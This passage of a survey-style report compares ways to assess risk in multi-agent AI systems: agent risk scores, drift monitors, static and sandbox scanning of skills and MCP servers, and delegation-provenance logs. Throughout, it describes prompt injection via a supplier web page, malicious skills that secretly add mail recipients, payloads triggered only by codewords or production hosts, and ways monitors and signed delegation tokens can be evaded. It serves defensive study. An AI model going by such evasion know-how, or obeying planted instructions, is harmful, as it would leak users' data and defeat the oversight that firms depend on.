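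A maximum has the opposite fault, since a second payment tool does not raise it. In a product, one low input can offset a high one. The payment sub-agent's score is a fifth of the mail sub-agent's only because a human approves its actions. If that human approves everything without reading it, the payment sub-agent's score is five times too low.

None of these rules covers permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Security researchers call the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found it in 628 of 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. In the supplier example, the reader agent sees untrusted content, while the mail sub-agent has the private files and the outgoing mail. A scorer that rates each agent separately would not detect the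 trifecta, because only the team as a whole has all three parts.

### Passing risk along the agent graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph has an arrow from agent i to agent j if j uses i's output or calls i as a tool. When an agent fails its behavioural test, every agent that the arrows lead to, directly or through others, is blocked until someone sorts out the failure. Each of them also gets a second, composite score:

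composite score = R + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

In the paper's simulation, the trade-execution orchestrator fails and blocks six agents. One is a report formatter three arrows downstream, with a static score of only 4.8. Because one failed and two blocked agents are upstream of it, its composite score is 29.8, higher than the capital reporter's. The composite score only indicates how much failure and blocking is upstream of an agent. Blocking depends only on the arrows, so the paper's theorem that a failure blocks exactly the agents downstream follows almost directly from the definition.

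All the penalties are zero before anything fails, so the mail sub-agent gets no extra points for taking orders based on reports from an agent that reads strangers' web pages, which is the risk the attack exploits. After a failure, the rule may block too much. An orchestrator uses its sub-agents' results and they use its briefs, so arrows run both ways. The paper removes these loops by making a separate copy of each agent for every round, but a failure in one sub-agent would still block the orchestrator and then every agent it briefs afterwards.

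Penalties that grow with distance also fit poorly with the few measurements available. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) measured risk at successive points in an agent system under attack. For indirect attacks, the measured risk mostly fell as the attack moved along the chain, but the later agents gave no protection against some other attacks.

The paper's second mechanism, drift detection, is really a runtime monitor. It turns the reasoning that an agent writes before each action into a list of numbers and averages these over runs that people have validated. It then compares that average, g, with p, the average over the latest 100 runs:

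D = 1 − cos(g, p)

D is 0 when the two averages point the same way. To set the alarm threshold, the method draws random samples from the validated runs 1,000 times and records how far the averages differ by chance. A value of D above the threshold leads to human review, and a value above 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent out of service. The sample sizes have to match those in live use. When the method instead compared two equal halves of the validated runs, it flagged healthy Tier 1 agents about 90% of the time.

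In the simulation, all seven failed or blocked agents exceeded the higher limit and the ten others stayed below the lower one. This is weak evidence because no language model took part, the "reasoning" was random numbers, and Narayanan and Nagaraj had added a large shift to exactly those seven agents. The average over 100 runs is also better suited to detecting slow change than a single attack, since one hijacked run, like the one that sent out the supplier contract, would hardly change the average. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and that an attacker who knew the baseline could stay close to it.

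### AURA's average

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score actions instead of whole agents. A developer can use their software before deployment, or an agent can call it while working. It proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the agent's work into actions, such as submitting a form.
2. A language model works out the context of each action, for example an untrusted website and an unverified user.
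3. The model proposes dimensions of risk, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, which a human can revise.
4. The model scores the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension in each context.
5. The software combines these into one number from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × Σ (u × s) ÷ Σ u

Here u is the weight of a dimension and s is its average score over the contexts where it applies. In the paper's sample settings, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead, one that scores from 30 to 60 needs safeguards, and one that scores above 60 goes to a human. The software stores the result and reuses it if the same action comes up again, which saves money but repeats any mistake.

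The paper's one worked case is an agent trying to sign up for an account on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user. Consent alone scores 0.80, but averaging it with the other factors puts the action just below the threshold for human review.

Averaging can hide a high risk in one dimension. If privacy scores 1.0 and four other dimensions of equal weight score 0.1 each, γ is 28 and the action goes ahead automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also compute the variance and advise reviewing the outliers when it is high, but their sample thresholds use only γ. They list fewer unintended registrations and data leaks under "observed value" but report no measurements of either.

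### OWASP's uplift

The AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS) applies to a flaw in an agent, not to the agent as such. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to the project's own announcement, Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10, and uses the agent's abilities to fill part of the gap up to 10:

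AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F ÷ 10 × E] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, tools, memory, changes of identity, the agent's ability to modify itself and its work with other agents. E depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and M falls from 1 to 0.67 as the safeguards get stronger.

In one of OWASP's examples, a hostile message passes through a customer-service agent and makes the agents behind it fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, F is 8 and E is 0.97, so with no safeguards the result is 9.4, which counts as critical. If the assessor changed the multi-agent factor from 1 to 0, so that the example no longer involved a chain of agents, the score would fall only to 9.1, which is still critical. The assessor's judgment of the safeguards affects the score much more. A compromised orchestrator scores 10.0 with no safeguards and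 6.7, two severity bands lower, with strong ones. The document calls the limit of 0.67 provisional until real deployments provide data.

OWASP's ten examples start with CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4, but their final scores all fall between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. A firm with ten such findings would learn little about which to fix first. OWASP also warns against averaging the final scores, because the steps between them are not equal. That is good advice, but the same objection applies to adding ten ratings of different things to get F.

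### Thirteen agent descriptions

Dutta and Moharir propose a standard format for describing what an agent may do, modelled on the lists of components that software suppliers provide. They used it to describe 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, MetaGPT and OpenHands, and scored each agent's risk from 0 to 100. The score is based on the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, its memory, and weak governance such as missing logs or approvals.

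Seven of the 13 agents fell into the paper's high-risk quadrant, for agents with both high autonomy and a dangerous tool. Only AutoGPT, with 71.0, reached the High band of the score. The quadrant and the score summarize the same description of each agent, yet six agents are high-risk only by the quadrant. Dutta and Moharir reasonably treat the quadrant as a signal for review rather than a verdict on safety, but a firm still has to choose which measure to act on.

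Dutta and Moharir's main result is that the descriptions made 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary list of software components. A full score was close to guaranteed, because they chose the categories and designed the fields to match them. Their program also found all 33 of the configuration changes they made, such as adding a tool or switching off logging. This was also to be expected, because each change altered a field that the description records, and comparing two files will always find a changed field. The comparison is still useful, because somebody may otherwise give an agent a new permission without anyone noticing.

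They also built a second formula with different weights. The two formulas ranked the 13 agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label to only six of them (46%). This is evidence of how much the choice of weights matters. It doesn't show whether either formula predicts which agents will cause harm, because both use the same descriptions and could both be wrong even where they agree.

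### What would validate a score

The direct test of a static risk score is to score many agents, leave the scores unchanged, and see whether the agents with high scores have more or worse incidents over the following year. Whoever records the incidents should not know the scores. The score should also predict incidents better than a simpler measure, such as the number of tools each agent has.

The comparison has to account for how much people use each agent. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, a news account of another OWASP report, says that the number of published security warnings seems to depend on adoption and community activity, not only on autonomy. A popular agent with a low score could easily have more incidents than a little-used one with a high score.

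No test of this kind appears to have been published for any agent risk score. Such a test would have to be far larger than the studies so far. If 6% of high-scoring agents and 2% of low-scoring ones had an incident in a year, a study would need roughly 375 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At those rates, 13 agents would be expected to have less than one incident in total over the year.

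The marketplace study by Pandey, Singh and colleagues comes closest. A language model read all the files in each of the 6,309 skills, assigned an exposure level that reflects how much the skill could reach, and judged whether the skill was malicious or suspicious. The exposure level includes factors much like OWASP's, such as autonomy and memory.

| Exposure level | Skills | Malicious or suspicious | Share |
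|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,030 | 23 | 2.2% |
| High | 872 | 127 | 14.6% |
| Critical | 749 | 188 | 25.1% |

The top two levels hold about a quarter of the skills and 93% of the flagged ones. If a firm inspected only those levels, 19% of the skills it inspected would be flagged, compared with 5.4% of all skills. This somewhat supports the idea that a static score can concentrate the bad cases and so give a monitor a higher base rate.

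This support is weaker than the table suggests. The same model produced both columns from the same files, so it may have given some skills a high exposure level because they looked hostile. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were hacking tools that their makers published openly, and such tools have a wide reach by nature. Human reviewers read 140 of the skills judged benign and found no missed threat, but the study does not report how many of the flagged skills were malicious. Above all, the verdict concerns what a skill contains, and nobody tracked which skills later did harm. A harmless agent that an attacker takes over, like the mail sub-agent, would not appear in the last two columns.

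### Limiting damage without a forecast

A firm can reduce the loss from an attack without knowing which agent the attacker will reach. Suppose each of ten agents is equally likely to be compromised. One could cause a loss of 1,000,000 and the other nine 10,000 each, so the average loss per compromise is 109,000. If the firm restricts the first agent so that it can cause a loss of at most 100,000, the average falls to 19,000, a reduction of 83%. Blocking the mail sub-agent's messages to outsiders limits the loss in the same way, whichever page or agent the instruction came from.

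This is the best argument for static scores, and it holds even if they don't predict which agents will be compromised. A program can compute most of them from a configuration file in moments. They are also available before any harm occurs, whereas a monitor may raise its alarm after the contract has gone. OWASP similarly recommends restricting the agent when a minor flaw gets a high score because of what the agent can do, since patching the flaw alone would not reduce the risk much.

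The argument does require the score to rank possible damage correctly. A firm could test this without waiting for incidents by compromising each agent in turn in a copy of the system and recording the worst damage that results. None of the four scoring proposals reports such a test. *RATION* (2026) comes closer by testing preset risk limits against planted attacks.

The list of permissions also has to be accurate. Pandey, Singh and colleagues could read the settings of 6,061 skills and found that only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their files could do. A declaration only lets a skill use the listed tools without a confirmation prompt, and doesn't stop it from using others. A scorer that relied on these declarations would score many of the skills too low, and a firm would leave them with permissions it didn't know they had.

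## Studies that examined the same components statically and at run time

Researchers have mostly tested static scores and runtime monitors on different systems, which makes the results hard to compare. A few studies allow a more direct comparison because they inspected the same components as files and also ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a hostile program can do little damage. The components were skills and MCP servers, which developers use to build sub-agents. The static scans read a component's code and instructions, so they use more information than a risk score based on declared permissions.

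Applying these results to whole sub-agents is an inference, because none of the studies scanned a complete sub-agent and then ran it under an orchestrator. A sub-agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its brief and its other tools. The scans look for components that are hostile or dangerous from the start, but the reader in the supplier example could consist entirely of harmless skills, pass every check at installation, and still relay the planted line when it opens the page that contains it.

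### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down as follows:

1. A program searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs another program. A language model also read the instructions, looking for hidden orders or attempts to override the user. Together they flagged 4,287 skills.
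2. The researchers ran each of these in a container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. In 762 cases they saw at least one runtime indicator, such as the bait leaving for an outside address.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills independently and confirmed 157 as malicious.

| Stage | Skills | Confirmed malicious among them |
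|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Static candidates | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Runtime indicator | 762 | 20.6% |

A reviewer working from the static list would have had to check 27 skills for each confirmed one, compared with about five after the sandbox runs. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers rejected were harmless tools that looked suspicious for legitimate reasons, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

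One of the confirmed skills, which handles email, contained instructions for the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking the user for permission or mentioning it. A mail sub-agent with this skill could truthfully report that it had sent the message, and the orchestrator would have no sign of the extra recipient.

The 3.7% includes only skills whose attacks the researchers confirmed. They also reviewed a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant malicious code that had not started within 60 seconds, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions, and 4.9% were legitimate tools. If the sample is representative and dormant code counts as malicious, the static stage had a precision of about 95%, and the sandbox stage with its review found only 4% of the malicious candidates. If only the multi-session attacks count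 as missed, that share rises to 67%.

The dormant share is probably too high. The sample implies only about 200 harmless tools among all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, but if most of the 605 rejected skills were harmless tools, there were at least 303. The dormant share would also mean that about 4% of all public skills are malware. Still, the range shows that precision depends heavily on how one classifies code that looks hostile but hasn't acted.

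The static stage's recall, the share of all malicious skills that it flagged, is unknown because the researchers checked hardly any of the 94,093 skills it dropped. They reviewed and ran 150 of these as harmless examples for a separate test, after replacing 12 on which the reviewers disagreed. Even if a random sample of 150 contained no malicious skills, up to 2% of the dropped skills could be malicious. That would be nearly 1,900 skills, twelve times as many as the study confirmed.

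Liu and colleagues also report a precision of 99.6% on the separate test. The same procedure had already confirmed that test's 150 malicious skills, and the 150 harmless ones had matched no static pattern, so the figure doesn't apply to a registry. The 157 cases also have limited variety, since 85 came from one publisher that used a single template to imitate well-known brands.

### A missing parser and facts that no file contains

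Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested a scanner with two parts. The static part searches a server's source code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. The dynamic part starts the server in a container, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records which files, programs and network connections it uses. They applied both to a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

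| Method | Python servers | JavaScript servers |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Execution | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The seven misses are weak evidence about static analysis in general, because the static part can't read JavaScript. One missed server used `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and a simple keyword search of the file would find it. A developer could close this gap by adding JavaScript support.

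Execution's perfect score also overstates how well it did. All nine servers were vulnerable, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. Five of the seven JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to prompt injection. The scanner was probably reacting to something these servers have in common, such as the files and connections they open at startup, so a harmless JavaScript server might have scored the same.

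In a different test by Huang and colleagues, the static part checked 491 examples of tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and flagged 367 (75%). The others contained none of the signs on its list. It also rated every example as low or medium risk, so a firm that blocked only critical findings, as the paper suggests for automatic checks, would have let all of them through. A new parser wouldn't fix this weakness, but a checker that interpreted text better could improve both results.

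Some facts about an MCP server are not in its published code. Whether it requires a login, for example, can depend on how its operator set it up. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live MCP servers on the public internet and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who may use a service. A server can also change its tool descriptions after an agent has accepted them. Padilla's software checks for this by requesting the list of tools, then requesting it again after waiting 30 seconds or calling a tool.

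Padilla argues that analyzing source code alone would not have found three flaws described in detail. This is doubtful for one flaw, in which a server put the user's text straight into a database query, because static analysis tools have checked for this mistake for decades. The argument is stronger for a tool that fetched any web address it received. The code would show that the tool accepts an internal address where a cloud provider keeps credentials, but only a request to the running server could show that the server could reach that address.

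Results from a live server also go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on one day in July 2026, 193 had disappeared three days later. A firm whose sub-agents use remote servers would need to repeat its checks often, whichever method it chose.

### What leaves a trace in the files

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, measured which attacks a program can find from structure alone, without understanding what the text means. Their scanner gives a skill five scores from 0 to 100 and adds them up with weights:

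S = 0.15 s₁ + 0.20 s₂ + 0.30 s₃ + 0.15 s₄ + 0.10 s₅ + bonus

s₁ measures the density of dangerous commands, s₂ detects the unusual statistics of encoded text, and s₃ follows data from a secret file through a transformation to the network. A high s₄ means an unusual combination of software libraries, and a high s₅ means the code does things its description doesn't declare. The bonus is 5 or 10 points if several of these signs occur together. The scanner flags a skill at 25 points.

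The researchers tested the scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones they made themselves. It flagged 62% of the malicious skills and, going by the reported precision, about 5% of the ordinary ones. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data and 93% of those that concealed code inside other content, because reading a password, encoding it and sending it out is a rare sequence in legitimate software. It caught 42% of the prompt injections, which contained blocks of code as well as persuasive text.

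The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed the user's files. Deleting someone's project folder takes the same command as clearing out temporary files, and the scanner has no information about which of the two the user wanted. These skills didn't raise any of the five scores, so weighting the scores differently wouldn't have helped. A new rule could flag every command that deletes files, but such commands are so common in legitimate skills that it would raise many false alarms.

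A language model that reads the whole skill can compare the skill's commands with its stated purpose. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on the skills from 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks. Ten of the attacks came from a public marketplace, and the researchers added the other 81 to popular harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Harmless flagged (of 50) |
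|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, an antivirus service | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco's static rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, patterns only | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own language-model reader | 80 | 2 |

The best outside scanner missed 41 attacks, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude from this that firms also need defences at run time. But their own reader flagged 80 attacks using the same files, so at least 30 of those 41 were detectable before anything ran. This suggests that the outside scanners did poorly mostly because they analysed the files poorly. The figure of 80 is probably too favourable, though, because the same team designed most of the attacks and wrote the reader's instructions.

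### An agent that weighs both kinds of evidence

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) passed static and runtime evidence about a skill to a third layer, a group of language-model agents that investigates the skill and gives a verdict. They then tested the agents on the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, removing one kind of evidence at a time. This is the most direct comparison available of what static and runtime analysis each add.

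| Evidence given to the agents | Malicious found (of 80) | Harmless flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox findings | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Sandbox findings improved both columns of the table. Static findings almost eliminated false alarms but nearly halved the number of attacks the agents found. The agents may have taken the lack of a serious static finding as a sign that a skill was harmless. The static findings came from general rules for malicious software, which work badly on skills. Used alone, one of the two rule collections raised a median of 55 alerts on harmless skills and 54.5 on malicious ones. The table is therefore weak evidence against static analysis in which a good reader examines the skill.

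The "sandbox findings" also include more than observed behaviour. To keep the runs safe, the researchers told the agent in the sandbox to skip dangerous steps and record what it had skipped and why. A dangerous instruction that the agent found in the skill but refused to carry out could therefore add a lot to the dynamic score. That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whereas the agents giving the verdict used smaller Qwen models, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model having read the skill first.

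Adding static findings to sandbox findings gained five detections and lost none. If the addition were as likely to lose a detection as to gain one, a five-to-zero split would still occur about 6% of the time. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill in the sandbox only once. It is reasonable to expect the two kinds of evidence to complement each other, but 140 skills are too few to estimate how much.

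Cisco's scanner also produced different results in this test and the *AgentTrap* test. Here, without its language model, it found 73 of the 80 malicious skills (91%) and flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones (55%). In the *AgentTrap* test, Cisco's static rules found 29% of the malicious skills and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The scanner versions, the alarm thresholds or the skills could explain the difference. A firm can't rely on either pair of figures for its own sub-agents without testing the scanner on skills like the ones they use.

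### What a sandbox run misses

An attack shows up in a sandbox only if something triggers it there. One skill that Liu and colleagues describe downloads its harmful part only on a machine with a production name, outside office hours and with administrator rights. Two others activate only when given a codeword. An attack can also store something in one session and use it in the next, and a program may detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs elsewhere. Longer runs help catch attacks that use simple delays, but not attacks that need a codeword the tester doesn't know.

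The agent that uses the skill also matters. Besides the file scans, *AgentTrap* measures whether agents carry out the attacks in their skills. This tests the agents' resistance rather than a runtime detector, but it shows how often a detector would have had anything to detect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a minimal set of tools, the attack either succeeded or met an explicit refusal in 47 of 91 runs. When the same model ran inside Claude Code, a full agent program, the number rose to 89. With GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 43 to 66 when the model ran inside the Codex program. In most of the remaining runs, the agent never reached the attack or left no evidence of one.

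A run with a minimal agent that shows no problems is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe. The most realistic test of a sub-agent would use the model, tools and kinds of brief that it will have in deployment. Even then, the orchestrator may later write a brief that no tester anticipated, and that brief could trigger a failure.

### Scanners in series and in parallel

In a series, each scanner passes only the suspicious skills on to the next, and a skill counts as malicious if every scanner flags it. In parallel, every scanner checks every skill and one alarm is enough. If d₁ and d₂ are the detection rates of two scanners, f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates, and their errors are independent:

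- **Series:** detection = d₁ × d₂, false positives = f₁ × f₂
- **Parallel:** detection = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂), false positives = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Published rates give a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that the static scanner has the same rates as SkillsMetric (62.4% and 4.8%), and the second scanner has the same rates as the agents with sandbox findings (63 of 80 and 5 of 60).

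| Arrangement | Malicious skills found (of 160) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner alone | 100 | 4,800 |
| Sandbox scanner alone | 126 | 8,300 |
| Series | 79 | 400 |
| Parallel | 147 | 12,700 |

The rates come from different test sets, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the exact numbers don't matter much. The series arrangement misses half the malicious skills but raises few false alarms. The parallel arrangement finds nearly all the malicious skills, but its 12,700 false alarms far outnumber them because so few skills are malicious.

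Parallel scanning is most useful when the scanners miss different attacks, and some evidence suggests they do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 use malicious skills in a sandbox and counted how often its output showed awareness of the threat. The last column gives how often at least one of the two methods would succeed if their misses were independent.

| Attack | SkillsMetric | Claude in the sandbox | At least one |
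|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in plain text | 83% | 32% | 88% |
| Encoded attack code | 45% | 63% | 80% |
| Script fetched from elsewhere | 28% | 53% | 66% |
| Running a binary program | 42% | 84% | 91% |

This comparison is preliminary. It used about 20 to 30 skills of each kind, and Claude received only malicious ones, so it doesn't show how often Claude would warn about harmless skills. Claude often carried out part of the task even after warning about a threat, although it leaked the planted password in only one of 150 runs.

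Liu and colleagues argue for parallel scanning because attackers work in two ways. Of the 157 confirmed skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without overriding the agent's instructions, 16 overrode the instructions without such a download, and eight did both. Monitoring code as it runs suits the first group, while reading the instructions suits the second. But their own study scanned in series, and its runtime indicators were mostly things that code does, such as sending data or gaining extra rights. It probably dropped some skills that attack only through their instructions, so there may be more than 16 of that kind.

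The main argument for running the checks in series is that it saves time. SkillsMetric scans 142 skills per second, whereas a language model reviews about one. At those speeds, the 138,133 public skills in one large collection would take 16 minutes to scan statically and 38 hours to review with the model. If the model reviews only the 1.75% that SkillsMetric flags, the whole job takes under an hour. Chen and colleagues estimate a roughly 50-fold saving.

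That saving excludes many of the cases for which they want a model. They propose it because it can judge intent, which their scanner can't, but at the 25-point threshold none of the 11 file-destroying skills and only 5 of the 12 prompt injections would reach it. If a registry also sent the model a random sample of unflagged skills, it could at least estimate how many harmful skills it is missing.

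Screening skills statically before running them is easier to justify when the later analysis is slow. In the tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, the agents took an average of 156 seconds per skill when they had all the evidence, in addition to a sandbox run of up to 300 seconds. Working through one skill at a time, the agents alone would need 177 days for all 98,380 skills, or about eight days for the 4,287 static candidates. Simple sandbox runs are faster. Liu and colleagues processed their whole collection in about 72 hours on a 64-core computer. With 64 containers at once, a single 60-second run of every skill would have taken about 26 hours, so computing time alone didn't force them to drop 94,093 skills first. Human review would have been harder to expand, because if even 5% of all skills had shown a runtime indicator, the two researchers would have had nearly 5,000 to read instead of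 762.

A registry with 100,000 skills therefore has little choice but to filter first. But a firm whose sub-agents use only 50 skills could run a static scan, a sandbox test and the agents' review on every skill in about six and a half hours. At the parallel rates above, it would get around six false alarms, few enough for someone to check by hand before the skills reach a sub-agent.

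## Records that link a sub-agent's action to its orchestrator and principal

Checking a sub-agent's components beforehand won't prevent every failure, and when one happens, the firm needs to know on whose orders the sub-agent acted. Ordinary logs often lack that information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical incomplete record. One agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent delegated the task or that the system picked the skill only during the run. Anyone investigating the leak would probably trace it no further than the second agent.

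Analyzing a log after a failure can yield at best a guess about a link that nobody recorded. Several proposals therefore call for recording the delegation chain while the agents work.

### Two measures on a log of five actions

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how much of the delegation chain a log preserves. For each relevant action, the true chain runs from the agent that acted back to the principal. The recovered chain is the longest unbroken part of it, starting from the agent that acted, that an auditor can rebuild from the log. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain, and attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length of the recovered chains:

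AC = actions with a full recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

ACD = Σ length of recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose four systems log five actions in the supplier example. The orchestrator's software and the web tool log the whole chain. The file store logs only the agent that opened a file, and the mail server logs the sender and the orchestrator that briefed it.

| Action | True chain | Recovered chain |
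|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator briefs the reader | orchestrator, employee | orchestrator, employee |
| Reader opens the supplier's page | reader, orchestrator, employee | reader, orchestrator, employee |
| Orchestrator briefs the mail sub-agent | orchestrator, employee | orchestrator, employee |
| Mail sub-agent opens the contract | mail sub-agent, orchestrator, employee | mail sub-agent |
| Mail sub-agent sends the contract | mail sub-agent, orchestrator, employee | mail sub-agent, orchestrator |

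Three of the five chains are complete, so AC is 60%. ACD is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.0, compared with 2.6 for a perfect log. The orchestrator may be serving dozens of employees at once, and the mail server doesn't record which task a message belongs to, so the auditor can't tell whose request led to the leak.

AC is 60%, but the two incomplete chains belong to the two actions that caused the harm. Both measures count every action equally, so a firm would benefit from computing them separately for actions that move data or money. ACD also rises with the depth of the system. If every true chain had five members and the log always missed the principal, ACD would be 4.0 and AC would be zero. Both measures require the true chain, which a firm knows for certain only in runs it staged.

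Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant record contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents followed the rule. For example, suppose agents may open contracts only on behalf of purchasing staff. If the file store never records the principal, its log can't show whether an agent broke that rule, no matter how many entries it has.

### A graph with "acted on behalf of" links

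A provenance graph stores these links. Its nodes are people, agents, actions and data. Each action is linked to the agent that carried it out and to the data it used and produced. An "acted on behalf of" link connects the agent to whoever gave it the task. This link has to apply to a single task, because an orchestrator that serves many employees acts for different employees on different tasks.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, recommend keeping two graphs apart. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the information graph records where content came from and where it went. In the supplier example, the two lead to different places:

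- **Delegation:** contract message → mail sub-agent → orchestrator → employee
- **Information:** contract message → orchestrator's brief → reader's report → supplier's page

The delegation graph shows an investigator the employee and the firm but not the reader or the page, while the information graph shows the entry point but not the person whose authority the agents used. A valid delegation chain is therefore not evidence that anyone in it caused the harm.

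Some harms, such as the split payment to the hotel, don't have a single chain. Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the part of the graph that contains every agent that influenced the outcome. In the hotel case, that part would include both payments and the orchestrator, but not the missing check on the total.

Any program that can write to the log can add an invented link, so a complete graph can still be false. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels. The lowest lets anyone change an entry unnoticed. The second prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. The third also stores in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change breaks the sequence. The highest uses a digital signature to let outsiders check the records without trusting the system that produced them. A firm that signs its log a week after a failure can't show that nobody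 altered it during that week.

### A token that gains an entry at every delegation

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, applies signatures to the delegation chain itself. HDP stands for Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol from the security company Helixar. Its central object is a token, a small file that travels with the task:

1. A person authorises a task, and an issuer, usually the firm's own software, creates the token. It contains the person's identifier, the session, an expiry time (24 hours later by default) and the scope. The scope describes the task in plain words and can list the permitted tools and the maximum number of delegations. The issuer signs all of this with a secret key.
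2. The orchestrator checks the token and adds a "hop", an entry with a sequence number, its own name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do.
3. Each sub-agent that receives the task adds a hop in the same way.
4. Before acting, the last agent checks the version, expiry, first signature, hop numbers, hop signatures, number of hops and session. If any check fails, it rejects the token.

Every hop has its own signature, which also covers everything before it:

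signature of hop n = Sign(first signature, hop 1, …, hop n − 1, new hop n)

If someone later changes hop 2, its signature and those of every hop after it no longer match, and no one can repair them without the secret key. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can check the token offline.

A valid token shows that the issuer recorded a person's authorisation with the stated scope and later signed the listed hops in the order given. In version 0.1, every hop is signed with the issuer's key, so Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature doesn't prove which agent produced the hop. If the agents hold copies of that key, a single compromised sub-agent could sign hops in any agent's name. If they send each hop to the issuer for signing, the token can still be checked offline, but adding a hop requires a connection to the issuer. Dalugoda plans separate keys for each agent in version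 0.2.

Separate keys would still not reveal whether the signer was compromised. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent hijacked by a planted instruction keeps its valid credentials, so every cryptographic check passes while the agent follows the attacker. In the supplier example, the orchestrator would accurately record a hop such as "send prices and contract to supplier", the mail sub-agent would add another, and the token would be valid. The token's scope mentions only prices, but HDP just records the scope and leaves other software to compare the agents' actions with it.

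Missing hops are the other weakness. Dalugoda argues that the signatures expose any removed hop, but this holds only for a hop in the middle, which later signatures cover. Removing hops from the end leaves a shorter chain that passes all seven checks. An agent can also pass the token on without adding a hop. If the orchestrator did this, the mail sub-agent would add hop 1, the numbering would have no gap, and the chain would run straight from the employee to the mail sub-agent. The chain would also look shorter than it was, which weakens the limit on the number of delegations. To notice the omission, the firm would have to compare the token with a separate list of the agents that took part.

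### Planner, executor, tool and authority

A list of agents in order doesn't show which of them decided on the harmful action. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents in regulated businesses, requires a fuller entry for every action:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain from the principal to the agent that acted. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the one that called the tool. "Auth" is the authority under which it acted, and C lists the rules that the software checked, with the results. For the contract message, the entry might be:

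- **P:** employee, orchestrator, mail sub-agent
- **Planner:** orchestrator
- **Executor:** mail sub-agent
- **Tool:** send mail
- **Auth:** read files, send mail to anyone
- **C:** attachment free of viruses: passed

If the mail sub-agent had attached the contract on its own initiative, the record would list it as the planner, and the firm would know to repair that agent instead. The last field shows that no rule about confidential attachments was in force. SARC keeps these entries in a tree, with each sub-agent's records under the delegation that started them, and forbids the orchestrator from replacing them with a summary. Otherwise, an auditor might find only that "the agent decided" something.

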